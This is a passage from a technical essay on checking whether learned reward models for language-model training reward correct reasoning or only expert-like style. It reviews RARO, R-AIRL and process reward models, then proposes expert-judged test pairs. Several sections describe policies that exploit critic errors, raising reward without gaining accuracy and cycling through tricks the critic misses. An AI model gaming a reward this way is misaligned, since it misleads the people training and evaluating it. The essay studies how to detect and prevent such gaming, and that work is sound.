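Fanconi and colleagues blame the dense reward's instability on the critic misjudging individual tokens, which makes the reward noisy. But noise alone would slow training, not let the policy keep raising its reward. Where the reward rose but accuracy didn't, the critic probably made consistent mistakes that the policy could exploit. The dense reward isn't always this bad. With Qwen3-4B, the policy trained on it reached 89.6%, close to the 90.4% reached with the sparse reward. This variation between models is a good reason to repeat the trial when the model changes.

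### RARO, whose critic sees only answers

Cai and colleagues had much better results with RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization). Its critic sees a question, the expert's answer and the policy's answer, and must either identify the expert's answer or declare a tie. The critic receives a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer and, in the mathematical tasks, 0.55 for a tie. The policy receives 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie. A single language model plays both roles. As critic, it reasons in writing before giving its verdict, but it never sees the policy's reasoning.

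RARO was tested on Countdown, where the policy has to combine four numbers to make 24, and on DeepMath, a large set of general mathematics problems. The last column of the table gives accuracy when the critic picks the best of 16 answers in a knockout tournament.

| Task and policy size | Untrained | Fine-tuned | RARO | True checker | RARO, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% | 75.0% |
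| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% | 53.6% |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4% | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% | 57.9% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% | 68.4% |

RARO achieved 94% of the improvement that a true checker gave on Countdown, but only 55% to 60% on DeepMath. Checking a Countdown answer takes a few lines of arithmetic, while checking a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem. The critic's ability to check answers therefore seems to limit what the policy can learn, as it did in the experiments by Bou and colleagues.

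The tournament is good evidence that the critic responds to correctness. During training, one of the two answers was always the expert's. In the tournament, both come from the policy, so the critic can't rely on recognising the expert's answer, yet its choices still raised accuracy by 9 to 21 points. Style can't explain much of this gain, because answers such as "π" or "(45 − 23) + (20/10)" can hardly vary in style. A majority vote over the same 16 answers would be a useful comparison for DeepMath, but less useful for Countdown, where a problem can have many different right answers.

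It is less clear that the critic learned to check answers from the demonstrations. For both tasks, its prompt asks it to compare the two answers and "determine which one is correct", and in the published examples it works through the mathematics to do so. When Cai and colleagues removed this written reasoning, the critic called every pair a tie, and the policy's accuracy on DeepMath dropped from 41.3% to 35.9%. On DeepMath the critic is also given the right answer during training, so calling a tie whenever the two answers match would be close to rewarding answer agreement. In practice it settled at ties for about 70% of pairs, far above the policy's accuracy, so many wrong answers probably earned a tie as well.

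RARO thus avoids the problem of style in reasoning traces by not scoring them. But this also means that the policy isn't penalised for reasoning badly on the way to a right answer. In one of the published Countdown traces, the policy tries 20 combinations before it finds the solution, and describes 36, 41.459 and 50 as "too low" although the target is 24.

Cai and colleagues' ablations remove the critic's reasoning, the pairwise comparison, the tie option, the shared model and the store of old answers that the critic keeps training on. None of the ablations changes an answer's style, and the appendices contain no other test of style. This gap hardly matters for Countdown, but it matters for poetry, their third task, where the critic reads the whole poem. According to GPT-5, the 7-billion-parameter policy's poems beat the human originals 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% after supervised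 fine-tuning. The rewards oscillated during that run, and Cai and colleagues note that the critic may prefer very different answers at different points in training.

RARO also shows why a trial needs the second run with a checker. When Cai and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on Countdown with a learned critic, its accuracy improved and then declined. The policy trained with a true checker declined in the same way, so the decline alone does not show a flaw in the learned critic.

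### How long a trial has to be

A short trial can miss problems that appear only later in training. In an experiment with video-editing agents, *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports that the reward for good working habits kept rising after update 30 while the reward for finished work fell. The agent kept gathering evidence and often never committed to a result. Phasing out the reward for working habits between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, a hand-built reward with separate points for behaviour and for right answers diverged from accuracy only at step 1302. RARO without its store of old answers began to oscillate severely after about 300 steps, apparently because the policy cycled through tricks that the critic could no longer detect.

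The size of the policy can also affect how long a trial run needs to be. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges to supply the reward and a larger judge to measure quality. When the judges supplying the reward reasoned before giving a verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320. The two smaller policies were still near their best when training ended, around step 460. A short trial on a small policy could therefore miss a failure that would appear early in a large one.

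The baker example suggests why the first steps can be misleading. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy already produces, and the policy rarely writes in the teacher's style. Take a simple policy with one adjustable number for style and another for correctness, and train it by gradient ascent against the frozen critic. The share p of traces with a feature then grows at a rate proportional to

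$$[\,p(1-p)\,]^2 \times \text{the feature's effect on the reward}.$$

The product is 0.0475² × 5.89 = 0.013 for style and 0.24² × 1.79 = 0.103 for correctness. Accuracy therefore initially rises about eight times as fast as style, although style has more than three times the effect on the reward.

| Training time | Expert style | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 60% | −2.96 |
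| 1.0 | 7% | 69% | −2.69 |
| 4.2 | 50% | 85% | +0.14 |
| 8.4 | 95% | 92% | +2.92 |

Correctness accounts for 61% of the reward's rise up to time 1, but only 10% of its rise between time 1 and time 4.2. In a trial that stopped at time 1, the reward would therefore appear to measure correctness.

Accuracy keeps improving in the example because the critic can detect errors. With a critic that detects only style, accuracy would stay at 60%, and the reward would have risen by only 0.10 at time 1, which is easy to overlook. Starting the trial from a policy fine-tuned on some expert traces would make such effects appear sooner, because that policy produces the expert's style often enough for training to reinforce it.

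### Whether static scores predict the outcome of training

Trial runs take a lot of compute, so it would be convenient to replace them with a score on fixed traces. Recent work on language models is mostly discouraging, though nearly all of it is about rewards learned from preferences rather than demonstrations.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models against each of 13 reward models and measured how much the language models improved, using another reward model as the ground truth. They compared this improvement with each reward model's ranking accuracy, the share of examples in which it scores the better response highest. The rank correlation between improvement and accuracy stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

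Their theory explains why the same number of ranking errors can do very different amounts of harm. Incorrectly scoring a response below the policy's average reward usually does little damage, because training moves away from such responses anyway. Errors on responses that the policy almost never writes also have little effect at first. A mediocre response that the policy writes often can do more harm, since training may settle on it and take a very long time to find something better. Scoring mediocre responses too low can therefore speed up learning.

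In the baker example, a wrong trace in the teacher's style scores far above the policy's average, so this is the harmful kind of error. Only 2% of traces are like this to begin with, however. Shang and colleagues propose a version of ranking accuracy that ignores mistakes about responses below the policy's average. It usually predicted the results of training better than the ordinary version, but the correlation was still weak.

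Raychev and colleagues found that more accurate judges often trained worse policies. Judges that reasoned first agreed more often with the reference judge on fixed pairs of stories, but judges that answered immediately trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. The training methods for the two kinds of judge also differed, so reasoning may not be the cause. However, even within a single training run, a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

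These results depend on the reference judge. A different judge preferred the policies trained by immediate answers in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is no better than chance. One of the highly rated policies began 94% of its stories with the same line.

Two smaller comparisons support the same conclusion. *R-Align* (2026) trained a Qwen3-8B policy against each of two judges with similar benchmark scores. The reward rose in both runs, but one policy kept improving and the other collapsed. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations between benchmark scores and results after training of 0.37 for its own benchmark and 0.03 and 0.14 for two others. All three values are consistent with a comparison of six reward models, which is too few to distinguish any of them from zero.

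Robotics provides a counterexample. *RoboReward* (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model to predict rewards from videos of simulated robots, and found a strong positive correlation between the accuracy of its predictions and how well robots learned from them. The result could differ because a simulator supplied the true rewards, or because a robot arm may have fewer ways than a writer to look successful without succeeding.

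R-AIRL's results allow a rough check of whether AUROC or calibration error predicts which reward learned from demonstrations will train the most accurate policy. Of the sparse, interval and dense rewards, the one with the highest AUROC produced the most accurate policy in three of the nine combinations of model and dataset, as many as expected from guessing. The one with the lowest calibration error did so in four, and the sparse reward did so in seven. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the dense reward had a slightly higher AUROC than the sparse one but trained a policy that was 47 points less accurate.

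This check has a weakness because the AUROCs appear to come from each reward's own trained policy. If a reward makes its policy worse, the policy may make more obvious errors, which would raise that reward's AUROC. A fair comparison would score the same traces with every reward before any policy trains on them.

Large differences in static scores may still indicate which reward will train a better policy. In the ablation on Qwen2.5-3B, the reward with an AUROC of 62% trained a policy that reached only 31% accuracy. The versions with answer agreement had AUROCs from 77% to 85% and all trained policies to between 56% and 58% accuracy, so AUROC differences among them did not help in choosing a reward to train on.

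## Carrying the result over to fields without a checker

All of these tests require knowing which traces are right. In mathematics, a program can check this, but the people who most need learned rewards work on legal opinions, treatment plans and essays, which no program can check. They can either test on mathematics and hope the result carries over, or have experts check a small set of traces from their own field.

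The value of a pass in mathematics to a field without a checker, such as law, depends on whether people there reuse the critic itself or only the training method. If they apply a critic trained on mathematical traces to legal ones, that critic has at least been tested. More often they will use the same method to train a new critic on lawyers' traces. Nobody has tested that new critic, so the pass shows only that the method can produce a good one. Even that is doubtful for R-AIRL, because its best results relied on answer agreement, which is close to having a checker.

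### What has to carry over

Suppose a lease requires written notice at least 60 days before it ends. The tenant phones the landlord 70 days before the end and sends a letter 50 days before. Was the notice in time?

| Version | Trace |
|---|---|
| Right, plain style | the call doesn't count because the lease says written. the letter came 50 days before and it needed 60. so no, too late. |
| Wrong, lawyer's style | The lease requires sixty days' notice. The tenant notified the landlord seventy days before expiry. Notice was accordingly timely. |

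Passing the test in mathematics doesn't show that a learned reward will ignore style in law, because the marks of expert style differ between the two fields. A critic that ignores the layout of equations may still respond to "accordingly", citations or defined terms. Legal prose also leaves more room for style than arithmetic does, so style may separate the experts from the policy more clearly and get more weight in the reward.

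The errors would also have to be similar. The second trace leaves out the word "written" but contains no false calculation, and a critic that learned about errors from flipped signs and shifted numbers has had no examples of such an omission.

The critic also has to recognise the error, which can take specialist knowledge. It can't penalise a dangerous dose if nothing in its training indicated which doses are dangerous. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that rewards in medicine, finance and science need a component specific to the field, such as a check against clinical guidelines, because a right answer reached by flawed reasoning can still harm a patient. Such components could also serve as partial checkers for testing. For example, a program can check whether a cited case exists even if it can't judge the argument built on it.

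### Transfer between R-AIRL's datasets

Fanconi and colleagues tested whether a finished reward could be applied to a different dataset. They took interval rewards built on Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, each trained on GSM8K, MMLU-Pro or MedReason, and used each one to pick the best of 16 traces for problems from all three datasets. The reward's pick beat a random one in all 18 combinations of model, training dataset and test dataset. In the 12 combinations where the training and test datasets differed, the largest gains were 13.0 points with Qwen3-4B and 12.1 with Llama3.1-8B.

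Both of those gains came from rewards trained on medical questions and applied to GSM8K, and they equal the gains from rewards trained on GSM8K itself. Training on medical questions teaches little arithmetic, so these rewards probably relied on something general. This could be the base model's existing ability to follow a calculation, or signs of faulty reasoning, such as a trace that contradicts itself. That is encouraging for transfer, although general signals can also reflect good writing rather than correct reasoning.

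The experiment could hardly have revealed a preference for style, because all the traces came from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, after fine-tuning on expert traces. If 95% of such a model's traces are in the experts' style, only 9.5% of pairs of traces for the same problem differ in style. A preference for style can't affect the ranking in the other pairs.

The fields also overlapped. Eight of the 12 combinations involve MMLU-Pro, which includes mathematics and health questions, so only the four between GSM8K and MedReason cross a clear boundary. Every problem had a checkable answer, and the training data depended on those answers for more than answer agreement. To make bad examples for MedReason and MMLU-Pro, Fanconi and colleagues had a language model write a plausible argument for each wrong option in a multiple-choice question, a method that requires a list of wrong options, which essay questions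 don't have.

### Mathematical reward models in other fields

Process reward models provide more evidence about distant fields, although they learned from correctness labels rather than demonstrations. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took reward models trained on mathematics and tested them on up to 150 MMLU-Pro questions in each of 14 subjects. They compared a majority vote over 16 solutions by Llama3.1-8B with votes weighted by the reward models. The last two columns give the gain over the unweighted vote, in percentage points.

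| Subject | Majority vote | Math-Shepherd | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40% | +1.73 | +4.80 |
| Physics | 58.53% | +3.34 | +2.94 |
| Chemistry | 58.67% | +1.46 | +2.00 |
| Psychology | 61.60% | −0.13 | +0.67 |
| Law | 35.93% | +1.31 | +0.35 |
| Philosophy | 44.83% | −0.13 | +0.34 |
| Biology | 75.38% | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| History | 49.20% | +0.67 | +0.20 |

The Qwen model helped in subjects with a lot of calculation and hardly at all elsewhere. Its gain in law was 0.35 points on 145 questions, or about half a question. Math-Shepherd fits this pattern less closely because it gained more in physics than in mathematics, but its gain in law was still only about two questions.

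These gains look small next to R-AIRL's 13 points partly because the baseline is harder to beat. With 16 traces, a majority vote usually beat R-AIRL's reward too, and the transfer experiment compared the reward only with a random pick.

Training a reward model on more fields helps. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a mathematical reward model on solutions from all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects, and report that it beat the majority vote in law by 7.9 points, compared with 1.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. (The 1.3 doesn't match the table, perhaps because the number of solutions differed.) To check whether the new model had just got used to MMLU-Pro's question format, they trained one version on the mathematics questions alone and another on an equally large random mix of subjects. The version trained on the mix did better, even in mathematics, so familiarity with the format doesn't explain the gain.

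A version built on Qwen's specialised mathematical model did worse than one built on Llama. Zeng and colleagues attributed this to the Qwen model's limited general knowledge.

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared two types of reward model: classifiers and generative models, which write out a check before giving a verdict. Training on one subject instead of all 14 greatly reduced best-of-16 accuracy for the classifiers, even on questions from that subject, but only modestly reduced it for the generative models. R-AIRL's critic is a classifier, so it might have the same weakness if trained on demonstrations from a single field.

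Classifiers that score each step beat those that score whole solutions on mathematical problems, but only matched them across the 14 subjects. Lee and colleagues attribute this to noisy step labels and long traces. If a reward model wrongly rejects 3% of sound steps, independently of one another, and a trace passes only if every step does, then a sound five-step trace passes 86% of the time. A legal opinion or a difficult diagnosis can easily take 40 steps, and a sound trace of that length would pass only 30% of the time.

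The step labels were noisy even though Zeng and colleagues gave the labeling model, Llama-3.1-70B, the right answer to each question and definitions of good and bad steps. On a small sample, people agreed with 83% of its verdicts that a solution was entirely correct and 70% of its verdicts that one contained an error. Without the answer and the definitions, those figures fell to 7% and 62%. A current model with good definitions might label steps well without the answer, but until someone shows that, training on more fields still depends on having known answers in those fields.

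Proof writing is a hard case within mathematics because the problem states the conclusion, so a flawed proof can still end with the right line. The nearest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues' solutions that have right answers but wrong steps. Existing open reward models missed most of the errors in them. A reward could therefore do well on numerical answers but be nearly useless for proofs.

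### Pairs judged by experts

In fields without a checker, the tester can have experts judge which of two traces is better reasoned, a correct one in plain style or a flawed one in expert style. This is the most important pair in the crossed design, and the lease traces are an example of it.

1. Take sound expert traces from the field, one per question.
2. Insert an error into a copy of each, keeping the expert's style.
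3. Rewrite the original in plain style, keeping its reasoning.
4. Have at least two experts judge each pair separately, without seeing the reward's scores or knowing which trace contains the inserted error.
5. Count how often the reward scores the experts' choice higher.

The errors in step 2 should be ones that occur in the field. Zeng and colleagues list five types that suit prose better than arithmetic slips: contradicting an earlier step, bringing in something irrelevant, stating a false fact, making a false assumption about the question, and misreading its context. For medicine and the natural sciences, testers can first try the reward on MR-Ben, a benchmark that scores each field separately, and should not spend experts' time on a reward that fails there. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) uses MR-Ben to compare reward models trained on mathematics and on planning problems.

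Some pairs should have both traces in the same style, because a failure on the crossed pairs can have two causes. If the experts always choose the sound trace, four idealised rewards would agree with them this often:

| What the reward responds to | Crossed pairs | Same-style pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 100% | 100% |
| Both, but style more strongly | 0% | 100% |
| Style only | 0% | 50% |
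| Neither | 50% | 50% |

A reward in the second row might be usable if everything it scores is written in the same style. A reward in the third row can't detect the field's errors at all, so removing its style bias wouldn't help.

### How many pairs are enough

On crossed pairs, agreement well below 50% is as informative as agreement well above it, so the test should be two-sided. To distinguish a true agreement rate p from chance, the number of pairs needed is approximately

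$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p - 0.5)^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For p = 75%, the numerator is 1.81 and the denominator is 0.0625, so 29 pairs are enough. For p = 60%, it takes 194 pairs.

The formula slightly underestimates the number of pairs needed when samples are small. With 29 pairs, an exact test requires 21 agreements, and a reward with 75% agreement has only a 71% chance of reaching that. With 30 pairs the requirement is still 21 and the chance rises to 80%, so the extra pair is worth adding. Each pair has to come from a different question, since several variations on one lease aren't independent.

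If an expert takes 20 minutes per pair and two experts judge each pair, 30 pairs take 20 hours of expert time and 194 take about 130. The smaller test gives only a rough estimate. Agreement on 22 of 29 pairs, for example, has a 95% interval of about 58% to 88%, and a reward at the bottom of that range would score the flawed trace higher in about two pairs out of five. Thirty pairs are also too few to show which errors the reward misses, because five types of error would get only six pairs each.

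### Experts who prefer fluent writing

Experts may also be swayed by style, which could bias the test as well as add noise. A reward that responds only to style scores the flawed trace higher in every crossed pair. If polished writing misleads the experts in 60% of the pairs, that reward matches their judgments 60% of the time. With 194 pairs, this agreement would probably be statistically significant, so the reward would pass the test despite ranking every crossed pair wrongly.

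There is some evidence that style can affect how well people judge reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, which tested people on explanations of moral scenarios, a confident tone made them less likely to notice errors in the reasoning but didn't reduce their reliance on it. Specialists judging work in their own field would probably do better, but even careful human labels contain many mistakes. Zeng and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 80% of the labels are right in PRM800K, a large set of mathematical solutions that people marked step by step, and mathematics is easier to check than most fields.

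Expert mistakes unrelated to style make the test less sensitive. Suppose the reward and the experts each prefer the sound trace in 80% of pairs, and their mistakes are independent. They then agree in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs. Distinguishing that from the 50% expected by chance takes 59 pairs, compared with 20 if the experts were always right.

Blind, step-by-step review is the usual reply to concerns about fluent writing. An expert who has to mark the first unsound step in each trace before choosing between them can't rely on a general impression. This seems to work for false statements, but it may not catch omissions. In the lawyer's version of the lease problem, each sentence looks acceptable by itself, and the mistake is an omission. Before reading either trace, experts could list what an answer has to cover. For the lease, that list would include whether the notice was in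 writing.

Blinding can hide who wrote a trace and how the reward scored it, but it can't hide the trace's style. The tester can instead show the experts both arguments rewritten in the same plain style, while the reward scores the originals. The experts then judge only the reasoning, provided the rewrite hasn't repaired the error, for example by restoring the word "written".

The tester can also use the inserted errors to test the experts. If the original trace was sound, the tester knows which trace in each pair is flawed and can count how often the experts miss the error. Giving some experts the polished version of the flawed trace and others the plain one would measure how much polish affects their judgements. If the effect is large, their judgements of polished text shouldn't decide whether the reward passes.

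A language model would be a cheaper judge, and Cai and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge poetry. But the judge may favor the same writing style as the critic, particularly if the two come from related models, and their agreement would then be weak evidence of quality. The demonstrations can have a similar bias. Cai and colleagues suggest highly upvoted answers on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, as a plentiful source of expert text. Voters may reward clear, confident writing as well as sound reasoning, so a critic trained on those answers could learn to favor that style before any expert sees a pair.
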